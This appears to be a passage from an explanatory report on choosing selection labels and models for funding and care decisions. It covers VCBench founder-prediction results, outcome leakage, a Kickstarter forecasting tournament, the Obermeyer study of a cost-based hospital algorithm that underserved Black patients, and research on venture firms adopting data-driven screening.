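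Sampled answers also aren't adapted to the scorer. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial Goodhart in their experiments because their models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are. Founders can already manipulate a proxy deliberately. Reinforcement learning, which trains the writer to earn higher scores, is a somewhat closer parallel to applicants who learn what a fund rewards. Gao and colleagues found a rise and fall there too, though the peak came at a higher KL.

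Tuning n or λ requires true outcomes for high-scoring cases, which are scarce even in a large log. Schweisthal and colleagues had 3,973 logged answers, but at n = 256 these carried about as much information as 25 answers drawn from the winners. In general, the useful share of a log is roughly 2/n. A fund that picks one applicant in a hundred and has 300 past outcomes would therefore have the equivalent of about six outcomes drawn from the winners, assuming it had funded those 300 at random.

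## Language models tested on predicting which founders succeed

A fund can find out fairly quickly whether a language model chooses founders well by testing it on founders whose results the fund already knows. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind with 9,000 profiles, mostly of people who founded American companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile gives the founder's industry, degrees (with the university's world ranking), earlier jobs, and any previous company that the founder sold or took public. All of this information dates from before the founder started the company. The researchers removed names, places and dates so that a model would have to judge the founders rather than remember them.

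### What counts as success

In VCBench, a founder counts as successful if their company sold for more than $500 million, went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors. By this definition, 810 of the founders, or 9%, succeeded.

Under the last of these conditions, a company that raised $600 million and then went bankrupt counts as a success even though its investors lost their money, while one that raised $5 million and sold for $400 million does not. The amount a company raises also reflects investors' opinions, so a model can score well by learning what investors prefer, such as graduates of famous universities, without learning which companies do well.

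A founder counts as unsuccessful if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no exit and no substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $100 million counts as neither a success nor a failure, even though an early investor might have made ten times their money on it. The test therefore compares very large successes with clear failures, which are probably easier to tell apart than real applicants, many of whom will end up somewhere in between.

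*From Ideas to Actions* (Qu, 2026) uses a related label for another set of companies and describes it as a proxy for financing and exits that doesn't measure profitability, product quality or social value. The same is true of VCBench's label, so it would be of little use to a charitable funder.

### What F0.5 makes a model do

The benchmark ranks models by a number called F0.5. It combines precision, which is the share of a model's picks that succeed, with recall, which is the share of all successes that the model picks:

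F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

The effect is easier to see in counts. If a model picks N founders, T of them succeed, and the whole set contains S successes, the formula becomes

F0.5 = 1.25 × T / (N + S/4).

Chen and colleagues tested nine language models. The table shows four of them, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall for each sixth of the data.

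| Model | Founders picked, out of 9,000 | Successes among them | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 449 | 131 | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 35 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.162 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | about 4,400 | 560 | 12.6% | 69.1% | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 24 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.118 |

GPT-4o scored highest of the nine models, GPT-5 came seventh and DeepSeek-V3 came last. Backing all 9,000 founders would score 0.110, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3. Yet a fund with ten places might well prefer GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3, because more than half of their picks succeeded. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because its most confident picks may have been better than the rest, but the published results don't rank its picks.

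A model tuned to F0.5 raises its score by accepting another founder whenever that founder's chance of success exceeds T / (N + S/4), which is 0.8 times the current F0.5. At a score of 0.25, the cut-off is 20%, regardless of how many places the fund has. The model would therefore accept venture A from the earlier example, which has a 30% chance of success, and reject venture B, which is more valuable but has a 3% chance.

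Chen and colleagues weight precision more heavily because, they say, false positives are worse for a venture investor than false negatives. *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which newly launched products will lead to a Series A (usually a startup's first large funding round), uses the same metric on the grounds that a poor lead takes up analysts' limited time, whereas a missed company may turn up again through another channel. This reasoning makes sense for deciding which applications analysts should read. When a fund decides where to invest, though, a bad pick loses it the stake and uses up one of the places in its portfolio, while a missed company may mean forgoing many times the stake.

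### The same precision in the real market

The base rate is the share of applicants who would succeed if the fund accepted them all. Chen and colleagues put it at 1.9% in the market but raised it to 9% in VCBench to make the test results more stable. Precision falls when successes are rarer, so a fund has to adjust GPT-4o's 29% precision on VCBench to the market rate before relying on it.

In VCBench, GPT-4o picked 131 of the 810 successful founders (16.2%) and 318 of the 8,190 unsuccessful ones (3.88%). If both rates held in a market of 10,000 founders, of whom 190 succeed, the model would pick 31 of the successful founders and 381 of the 9,810 others. Its precision, the share of its picks that succeed, would be about 7.5%, or about four times the base rate of 1.9%. The same conversion gives about 19% for GPT-5, though that figure is based on only 64 picks.

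Comparing precision across different base rates can make a model look much better than it is. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the public half of VCBench and set its threshold to maximise F0.5. The model reached an F0.5 of 0.246 with a precision of 25.1%, close to GPT-4o at almost no cost. But the paper calls it roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund, which is 25.1% divided by the market's base rate of 1.9%. At that base rate, the random forest's precision would be about 6.2%, a little over three times the average.

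Chen and colleagues had to convert in the other direction to put human investors on their chart. They multiplied the investors' precision by 9/1.9, but warned that precision doesn't really scale this way. Their method puts the leading venture firms at 26.5%, while the conversion used above gives 23.2%, so their simpler method slightly overstated the firms' precision.

| Chooser | Precision at a 1.9% base rate | Precision at a 9% base rate |
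|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, a startup accelerator | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Leading venture firms | 5.6% | 23.2% |
| Random forest tuned to F0.5 | 6.2% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 29.1% |

On this arithmetic, GPT-4o has higher precision than the best firms, but its lead is not secure. VCBench leaves out the founders of middling companies, who may resemble successful founders more than clear failures do, so GPT-4o might wrongly accept more of them. If it accepted 5.3% of the market's unsuccessful founders instead of 3.9%, its precision would fall to 5.6% and it would lose its lead.

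The investors and the model also had different tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that investors can't choose freely from the list of founders, because access to deals depends on reputation and competition. But investors can meet the founders and hear the idea, and the backing of a leading firm may itself help a company raise $500 million. It is hard to say whether these differences favour the investors or the model overall.

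### How much a career history can tell

Chen and colleagues saw comparatively high precision in the fourth of their six portions of data, so they checked whether the models had recognised the founders. They found few cases where this had happened. They attribute the high precision to a concentration in that portion of founders with extreme earlier results, such as a previous company that was sold or went public for more than $500 million. In the published figures, only some of the models had higher precision there. DeepSeek-R1's was 50%, against its average of 38%, but GPT-4o's was slightly below its average.

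*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) examined how earlier exits related to success in 3,600 of the public profiles. Founders with no earlier exit succeeded 8.5% of the time, those with one 22.8%, and those with two 60%. A rule that picks everyone with an earlier exit scored 0.289 on another 900 profiles, better than any of the nine language models. Some of that was luck, since the same rule scored only 0.174 on the larger set, where 26 of its 106 picks succeeded. Across both sets it scored about 0.20, roughly level with o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

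Even so, a fund might gain little from such a rule, because other investors also know about those exits and the share price is likely to reflect them.

The rule also misses most of the successes, because 68 of the 81 successful founders in the smaller set had no earlier exit. Ihlamur found very little that distinguished those 68 from the failures. The best single sign was a match between the founder's background and the industry, which multiplied the success rate by only 1.38. After more than 120 experiments, Ihlamur's best model used 28 features and scored 0.303 on those 900 profiles. On the 4,500 that the organisers keep private, it scored 0.281, with 73 correct picks and 151 wrong ones. A language model extracted nine more features from the written version of each profile, but they added nothing because VCBench generates that text from the same records.

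Ihlamur's conclusion that predictions based on founders' careers can score no higher than about 0.25 to 0.30 is too strong, because the same paper lists two systems that scored higher. Policy Induction, in which a language model writes an investment policy and revises it based on its mistakes, reached 0.340. Verifiable-RL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward for predictions that match the recorded outcomes, reached 0.366. It comes from Vela Research, which also helped to create the benchmark.

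Verifiable-RL still led the leaderboard when Qu consulted it for a September 2026 paper. GPT-4o was still the best general-purpose model there, at 0.257. The nine models in the original test all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

Language models may have exceeded Ihlamur's limit by using patterns that the 28 features missed. They may also have used information that isn't in the profiles. Text written up to 2024 shows which industries produced giant companies in the 2010s, so a model trained on it has information that no investor had in 2012.

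### Facts that followed success

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a model's features record facts that arose after the funding decision, often because the company succeeded. For instance, a startup database may show how many people a company employs now, or a description rewritten after the company became famous. A model trained on such facts will do very well on old cases and much worse on new applicants, for whom the facts don't exist yet.

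Outcomes can also leak into a prediction when a language model recognises a founder from its training data. Chen and colleagues gave two models fuller profiles that hid little more than the founder's name. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.251 to 0.364 and o3's from 0.209 to 0.396. The fuller profiles also contained more legitimate information, but the researchers suspect that recognition accounts for more of the increase. In a separate test on 300 successful founders, a model without web access identified 17.2% of them from the fuller profiles and 1.3% from the anonymised ones. A model that could search the web still identified 15.1% from the anonymised profiles.

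Sometimes the only sign of a problem is a result that looks too good. In *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction*, Kumar, Yin and colleagues (2025) used data on 10,825 founders and almost the same definition of success. Their system predicts the total amount a company will raise, then converts that into a probability of success. They report an average error of under 4% for the funding forecast and a precision of 10.3 times the base rate. With a base rate of 8%, this means about 82% of the picks succeeded.

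An early-stage investor would be very surprised to forecast a company's lifetime funding this accurately. Kumar and colleagues built their features from public profiles and descriptions of the startups, but they give no cut-off date for either. The features may therefore include later information, though the missing dates don't prove it. A fund should ask for the dates before it believes the 82%, especially because total funding is part of the definition of success.

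The usual defence against leakage is to give each company a reference date, use only what the records contained on that date, and train on older companies and test on newer ones. *Leakage-Aware Time-Based Top-K Start-Up Ranking for Venture Capital Investment Success* (2026) follows this approach with 117,141 companies. However, it blanks out the funding history of any company that raised money after its reference date, so a blank can reveal that the company went on to raise more. This leak seems to have had little effect, because the funding features predicted exits no better than chance. The paper also gives figures for how much leakage inflates results, but they are unreliable because, according to its list of limitations, no such comparison was made.

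Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, measured how much hindsight leaked into a test of a British early-stage fund's system. The system uses a language model to score each applicant's pitch deck, and caps the scores for claims about markets, finances, customers and competitors that it can't confirm elsewhere, mostly on the web. When the researchers tried the system on past investments, it searched the web as it is today, where successful companies have collected press coverage and failed ones have often disappeared. It found confirmation in 64% of these categories of claim for investments that later more than doubled in value, against 38% for investments that the fund wrote off.

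The system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with what the investments turned out to be worth relative to their cost. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A baseline that used only the amount of outside confirmation reached 0.22, so hindsight may account for part of the result. This test is closer to an investor's goal than VCBench because it uses the size of the return. However, most of that return is unrealised, since £371 million of the portfolio's £417 million is an estimate of what unsold holdings are worth.

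Even the date of an investment can leak information about its outcome. The fund had not yet written off any of the 73 investments it had made in the previous two years, so the year of entry alone separated failures from the rest about as well as the full system did on older investments. To avoid this, Tang and Carson tested only on the 142 investments that were at least three years old.

### The Kickstarter tournament

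None of these leaks is possible if the models make their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran such a test in autumn 2025 with 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had all launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, without the amount raised so far. Nineteen language models then predicted which project in each pair would raise more. Each model judged every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and a project's rank depended on how many it won.

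The human competitors read the same summaries. A group of 346 managers each made three comparisons, and the researchers combined these into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects, working on paper and on camera so that they couldn't consult an AI. The researchers made all the predictions public before the results were known.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the money the projects raised, and it put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The GPT-5 models, apart from the smallest, reached between 0.67 and 0.71. The best of the three investors reached 0.45 and ordered 67% of the pairs correctly, while the weakest reached 0.04, which is hardly better than chance. The managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67.

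This is the strongest evidence in favour of such models, because nobody could have known the answers. But with only 30 projects, some of the differences are uncertain. The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but the gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The format may also have favoured the models. Each model judged every pair, while the managers' ranking combined judgements from hundreds of people, with little more than one judgement per comparison. A second round with 26 other projects and no human competitors gave somewhat lower correlations, but the models that did best in the first round mostly did well again.

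A fund only needs the top of the ranking to be right, so Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money each competitor's five highest-ranked projects raised, as a share of what the true top five raised. The managers scored 85%, as good as many of the leading models, and the best investor scored 50%. The managers had misordered mediocre projects, which hardly matters when choosing five. This measure depends heavily on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 69% of all the money. Ranking both in the top five guaranteed a score of at least 78%.

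The amounts in the paper's appendix also suggest that much of the task may have been knowing what Kickstarter's backers like to buy. Thirteen of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software, and the eight that raised the most were all physical. A rule that ranked every physical product above all the software, and made no other distinction, would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the outcome, better than any of the humans and not far behind the best models. The comparison isn't fair, because the rule was chosen with hindsight. But a venture fund that picked companies by what Kickstarter's backers like to buy would turn away most software companies.

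The models forecast how much money would be raised, which Csaszar and colleagues call an incomplete proxy for a venture's performance, although Tech Times (2026) reported the result as a forecast of which startups "will succeed". Money raised is the right target for a founder who wants to know how much a campaign will bring in, but it doesn't tell an investor what the product costs to make, whether it ever reaches the people who paid for it, or whether anyone buys it afterwards. The tournament shows that a language model can predict a market's near-term response from a short description better than managers who read the same text. Finding out whether that ability leads to better investments would take evidence from firms that have used such tools.

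## A hospital programme that selected patients by predicted cost

Venture funds rarely record anything closer to their goal than the label a model predicts, so they can't easily tell how many wrong picks an accurate model makes. Hospitals do have such records, and Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* to examine a commercial algorithm. It predicted patients' medical costs well, but when hospitals used it to allocate extra care, it passed over many of the sickest patients.

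### Two steps from the goal

American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited, and health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. No database records this benefit, which is a treatment effect (the difference the programme makes to a patient), so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer used cost as a proxy for need and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

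Selecting patients by predicted cost was a conventional choice. One aim of the programme was to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, tools of this type are used to score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims. They included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

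### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared each patient's score with the patient's costs, diagnoses and laboratory results in the year the score was meant to forecast.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. The difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in death rates.

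As forecasts of cost, however, the scores were nearly unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If R is the score and Y an outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

This was roughly true when Y was cost and clearly false when Y was illness. An audit that checked the scores only against the label, cost, would have passed the algorithm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* could show the problem because it also had data on illness.

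Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost gave them lower scores. If each extra illness added $1,800 to a patient's costs, a Black patient would need one more illness than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. Medical cost, like money raised in the tests on founders, depends partly on other people's decisions about whom to spend money on.

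This would not have been visible in simple averages. Black patients had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, and their average score was also slightly higher.

### Three labels and three lists of patients

To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had displaced, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

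The second figure overestimates what a better label would achieve. The researchers never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient, so the exercise gives a higher Black share than ranking everyone by illness would. It also used illnesses recorded in the year being forecast, which would not be available when a model makes its forecast.

In a second experiment, which is more useful to someone choosing a label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race. They trained one each for total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions, using two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. For each model, the table shows the share of each outcome that the top 3% of patients accounted for, and the percentage of those patients who were Black.

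| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance "notably similar" because no outcome varies by more than about four percentage points between them, while the share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles. This slightly overstates how well the cost label performs. The patients selected by predicted illness had 41% more chronic conditions in total than those selected by predicted cost, which is an important difference if the programme exists to manage such conditions.

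The researchers use the term label-choice bias for the difference between the best possible prediction of what the chooser wants and the prediction of a model trained on a recorded label. Nobody can observe the first of these, so they compare two labels with each other. If R and R′ are scores trained on different labels, and each cut-off t and t′ selects the same number of patients, the test is whether

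P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t′).

A large difference means the choice of label matters, but it doesn't show which label is better. The evidence against using cost as the label came from patients who had equal scores but unequal health.

Doctors did little to correct the selection. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other unrecorded factors also affected enrolment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement. Still, the result is discouraging for a fund that expects its partners to catch a model's mistakes when they review its shortlist.

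### The developer and the regulators

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then kept the same features and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The test used existing records, and the developer had not yet put the new label into use when the study appeared.

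In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm under the name Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but hospitals were using its predictions to decide who needed care.

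UnitedHealth also said that hospitals should consider many things besides the score, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it. The national replication partly answers her question, because it showed that the gap in health at equal scores was not limited to that centre. The harm the gap did elsewhere would depend on how other hospitals used the scores.

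The case has remained a standard example in American health policy. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. A review limited to algorithms that use race as an input would not have covered this one. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for hospital readmission models, includes the more relevant question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Wyden (2024) cited Optum's tool at a Senate Finance Committee hearing where Obermeyer testified. In January 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, called for equity audits of health-care AI, according to DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026).

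### Whether the label was the only problem

Some later work attributes more of the racial gap to the models' features. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, examined two models sold by their employer, the actuarial firm Milliman. These models also predict cost, but they don't use past costs as a feature and make limited use of procedure codes. In data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, one model showed almost no racial gap in health. In the top 3% of scores, white patients had 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients had 21.5.

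Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped to prevent bias, but their data may not have contained the spending gap that would cause it. In their age-matched sample, Black patients averaged 9.4 chronic conditions and $978 a month in costs, while white patients averaged 9.3 and $915. Medicare was therefore not spending less, on average, on Black patients than on about equally ill white patients, so training a model to predict cost could do less harm whichever features it used. However, the comparison counts only conditions that a doctor had recorded.

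Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, provide better evidence that the choice of features matters. They used a partly artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. They compared two models that predicted future costs, one using all the available information and the other leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and selected more Black patients.

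This goes against the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an example of how extra information can hurt. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of offences, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If the area has little effect on behaviour, including it in the model will improve predictions of arrest and worsen predictions of crime.

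More generally, let Y be the goal, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that could be added. If the model is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error for the goal whenever the averages of Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs. A founder's connections could be such a feature. Suppose two startups have raised the same amount. The one with the less connected founder may have needed a better product to do it, but the one with the better-connected founder will find it easier to raise more.

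A fund can't calculate the first covariance without some data on its goal. If the label differs from the goal only by random noise, extra features generally help, so dropping them without that data could make the model worse.

Changing the label may not fully solve the problem either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out that a diagnosis of diabetes depends on how regularly a patient sees a doctor, and that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related characteristics. A count of diagnosed conditions can therefore understate Black patients' illness, as their costs do. The laboratory results in the original study offer some protection against this, but patients also have to see a doctor to get laboratory tests.

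*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that even a perfectly accurate health record describes what happened under the care patients received, whereas a decision usually depends on what would happen under different care. A hospital could rank patients correctly by illness and still give places to people whom extra nursing would barely help. The three-label experiment doesn't test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

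### Comparing the picks before choosing a label

In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues repeated the three-label comparison on the released data and found the same pattern. The share of costs and illnesses among the selected patients varied by less than five percentage points in most comparisons, while the share of selected patients who were Black varied by more than ten. They also combined the three predictions with different weights. Changing the weights could alter the decision for more than twice as many patients as switching between nearly equally accurate models of a single label. But when they selected the top 10%, more than half of the patients were the same under every weighting.

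A fund can run the same comparison on past applicants whose outcomes it knows. It might train one model to predict exits, another to predict revenue after three years and a third to predict an expert panel's later rating of the work. All three should use the same features and select as many applicants as the fund has places. The fund can then compare the models' picks on all three outcomes, as in the hospital table, using applicants left out of the training data.

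The fund should also compare the names on the lists, and count them by any characteristic the label might skew, such as industry, region or whether the product is meant to make money. If the lists share eight names out of ten, the choice of label hardly matters and the fund can use the one with the most data. If they share only two, deciding which outcome the fund cares about is more urgent than improving any one model's accuracy. Names that appear on every list are safer choices, unless all the labels share a flaw. Costs and diagnoses may share one, since both can miss illness in patients who can't get to a doctor.

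To look for a shared flaw, the fund needs a more direct measure of its goal for at least some applicants. It could pay experts to assess a few hundred past projects in depth, then check whether different kinds of projects with the same score turned out equally good.

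## Venture capital firms that adopted data-driven screening

Some venture capital firms have used models to rank startups for long enough that researchers can compare their investments before and after the change. Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, found that these firms got better at choosing among startups that resemble earlier ones. The firms also shifted their investments towards such startups and became less likely to back the innovative companies that achieve rare, major success.

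### Better with the familiar, worse with breakthroughs

Dozens of venture firms have built private platforms that track startups automatically and score their prospects, Bonelli said in the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*. Outsiders can't see these platforms, but a firm that builds one has to hire people to run it. Crumling (2024) notes in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* that Bonelli and others have therefore used job postings to infer adoption.

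Bonelli measured how familiar each startup was by comparing the text of its business description with those of earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry, and calls this measure backward-similarity. A common way to compute the similarity of two texts is to turn each into a list of word counts, a and b, and take the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a| × |b|). If two descriptions each use 20 different words once and share 12 of them, their similarity is 12/20, or 0.6.

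A startup with high backward-similarity is in a business that investors have already tried. One with low backward-similarity is more likely to be innovative, but the measure can be wrong in both directions. An unoriginal company may describe itself in unusual terms, and "online payments for small shops" would fit both an imitator and a company with a much better way of handling payments.

Bonelli counted a startup as good quality if it survived and raised follow-on funding, and as a breakthrough if it had an IPO or obtained patents that many later patents cited. Firms that adopted data-driven screening became better at finding good-quality startups, but only among those with familiar businesses. They also became less likely to fund breakthroughs. A firm that checked its model against survival and follow-on funding would have concluded that the model was working well.

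Adoption may not have caused the change. Partners who had grown more cautious might have bought a scoring system and also started choosing safer companies. To address this, Bonelli uses the arrival of Amazon Web Services, which let companies rent computing power instead of buying their own machines. This made software and web companies much cheaper to start, so investors in those industries suddenly had many more startups to consider. Evaluating each one takes partners' time, so the increase gave these investors a reason to automate that was unrelated to their caution. If the investors who faced the largest increase then moved further towards familiar startups, automation is a likely cause.

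The argument holds only if cloud computing affected these investors' choices solely through automation, which is debatable. Venture firms changed how they invested after cloud computing arrived, because startups became cheaper to launch and so could be tested with less money. The surge in web companies could also have raised backward-similarity even without automation, because each new company had more predecessors to resemble. Comparing investors within the same industry and year would address the second problem but not necessarily the first. Bonelli calls the variation "plausibly exogenous" and says the results suggest causation, which seems about right.

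### Why past data favours familiar companies

In an earlier version of the paper, Bonelli explains the pattern by arguing that data technologies help investors most in forecasting outcomes that are common in past data. Unusual companies are harder to forecast because there are few earlier examples of each kind. Suppose a fund has records of 900 companies of a familiar type and ten of an unusual type, and 20% of each type succeeded. The standard error of a success rate p estimated from n companies is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 percentage points for the familiar type and 12.6 for the unusual one. A well-built model will shrink the second estimate heavily towards the average, as it would for the applicants with thin records discussed earlier.

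Shrinkage keeps unusual companies out of the top ranks even if they are just as good. Suppose true value has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both familiar and unusual startups, but the model's predictions have a correlation with true value of 0.6 for familiar startups and 0.2 for unusual ones. After correct shrinkage, the scores have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2. If the fund accepts scores above 1.2, about 2.3% of familiar startups pass, because the cutoff is two standard deviations above their average score, but only about one in a billion unusual startups passes, because for them it is six. The fund will back only familiar companies, although both groups contain the same proportion of excellent ones.

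As long as the label matches the fund's goal, rejecting unusual companies isn't a mistake in any single year. The fund can't tell which of them are excellent, so picking some would lower the average quality of its portfolio. The policy hurts the fund when unusual companies have larger payoffs that the label doesn't measure, or when the fund could learn something useful by investing in a few.

Major successes of every type are rare in past data too, so a fund has a statistical reason to train its model on more common outcomes, such as survival or follow-on funding, even if its partners care mainly about IPOs.

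An invented example shows how a model can reduce a fund's failures but also lower its average return. Before adopting the model, each of the fund's investments has a 50% chance of returning nothing, a 48% chance of returning 1.5 times the money and a 2% chance of returning 60 times. The average return is 0.72 + 1.20 = 1.92 times the money. After adoption, the chance of returning nothing falls to 40%, but the chance of a 60-fold return also falls, to 1.2%. The remaining 58.8% return 1.5 times the money, so the average falls to 0.88 + 0.72 = 1.60. Each percentage point lost from the chance of a 60-fold return cancels out a gain of 40 points in the chance of a 1.5-fold return. Bonelli's outcomes suggest that real adopters reduced their returns in this way, but don't prove it, because IPOs and citations are not returns.

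In *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, Mazet Sonilhac asks whether backward-looking models might also lead entrepreneurs to start more companies like those of the past. This has not been established, but if it happens, later models will have even fewer unusual companies to learn from.

### New places and new industries

Crumling's results look more encouraging. The study covers 927 American venture firms between 2010 and 2022 and counts a firm as data-driven from the date it first hired a data scientist or someone in a similar role. It excludes data scientists whose job was to help portfolio companies. A qualifying hire shows that a firm had the means to build a model, but not how much weight its partners gave the model's scores.

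Venture capital depends heavily on personal contacts. About 60% of deals come through investors' professional networks, and over two-thirds of American venture activity is in California, Massachusetts and New York. A model that searches the web can find companies without an introduction. After adopting data technologies, firms made 15% more investments a year outside those three states, or about half an extra investment. In areas with fewer than 25 venture investments in the previous five years, the increase was 60%, or only 0.15 investments a year. These figures imply that a typical firm went from investing in such an area once every four years to once every two and a half.

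After adoption, specialist firms were also about 40% more likely to invest in a different industry. Crumling defined specialists as firms that had made more than 40% of their investments in one industry over the previous five years. Crumling's post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists*, describes a later version of the study. It combines geography and industry and reports about 20% more out-of-network investments a year. Adopters were particularly likely to add first-time founders and founders who had not attended elite universities. This is some evidence against the fear that a model will simply learn investors' taste for prestige.

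A growing firm might hire data scientists and expand into new regions at the same time, so Crumling looked at firms that hired a venture partner instead. Those firms made more investments, but only inside the usual hubs. The results held in another test that combined differences in firms' early exposure to AI with the timing of their fundraising, since a firm that has just raised a fund can better afford new staff. Some firms may still have hired a data scientist because they had already decided to invest in new regions, although the fundraising test should reduce that problem.

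In the 2024 version, adopters' investments outside the hubs were more likely to fail than those inside them, but also more likely to go public or become unicorns (private companies valued at over $1 billion). Crumling suggests that adopters may have chosen weaker companies outside the hubs, or may have given up more readily on struggling companies that were too far away to supervise.

In ECGI's post on the later version, the long-run result covers only startups that survived the early funding rounds. Among these, adopters' out-of-network investments were more likely to achieve a major success than either their in-network investments or other firms' out-of-network ones. A group can have a higher success rate among survivors but a lower one among all the startups funded. Suppose 60 of 100 in-network startups survive and six become major successes, while 40 of 100 out-of-network startups survive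 and five do. The success rate among survivors is 10% in-network and 12.5% out-of-network, but among all startups funded it is 6% in-network and 5% out-of-network. The 2024 result is not limited to survivors, so it is more useful to an investor deciding where to put money.

After an adopter first invested in a region with little venture activity, activity there rose by roughly 10 to 30% across several measures. Crumling suggests that the investment draws other investors' attention to the region. However, the 2024 version also found that adopters favoured areas where entrepreneurship was already growing, so some of the increase may have happened anyway.

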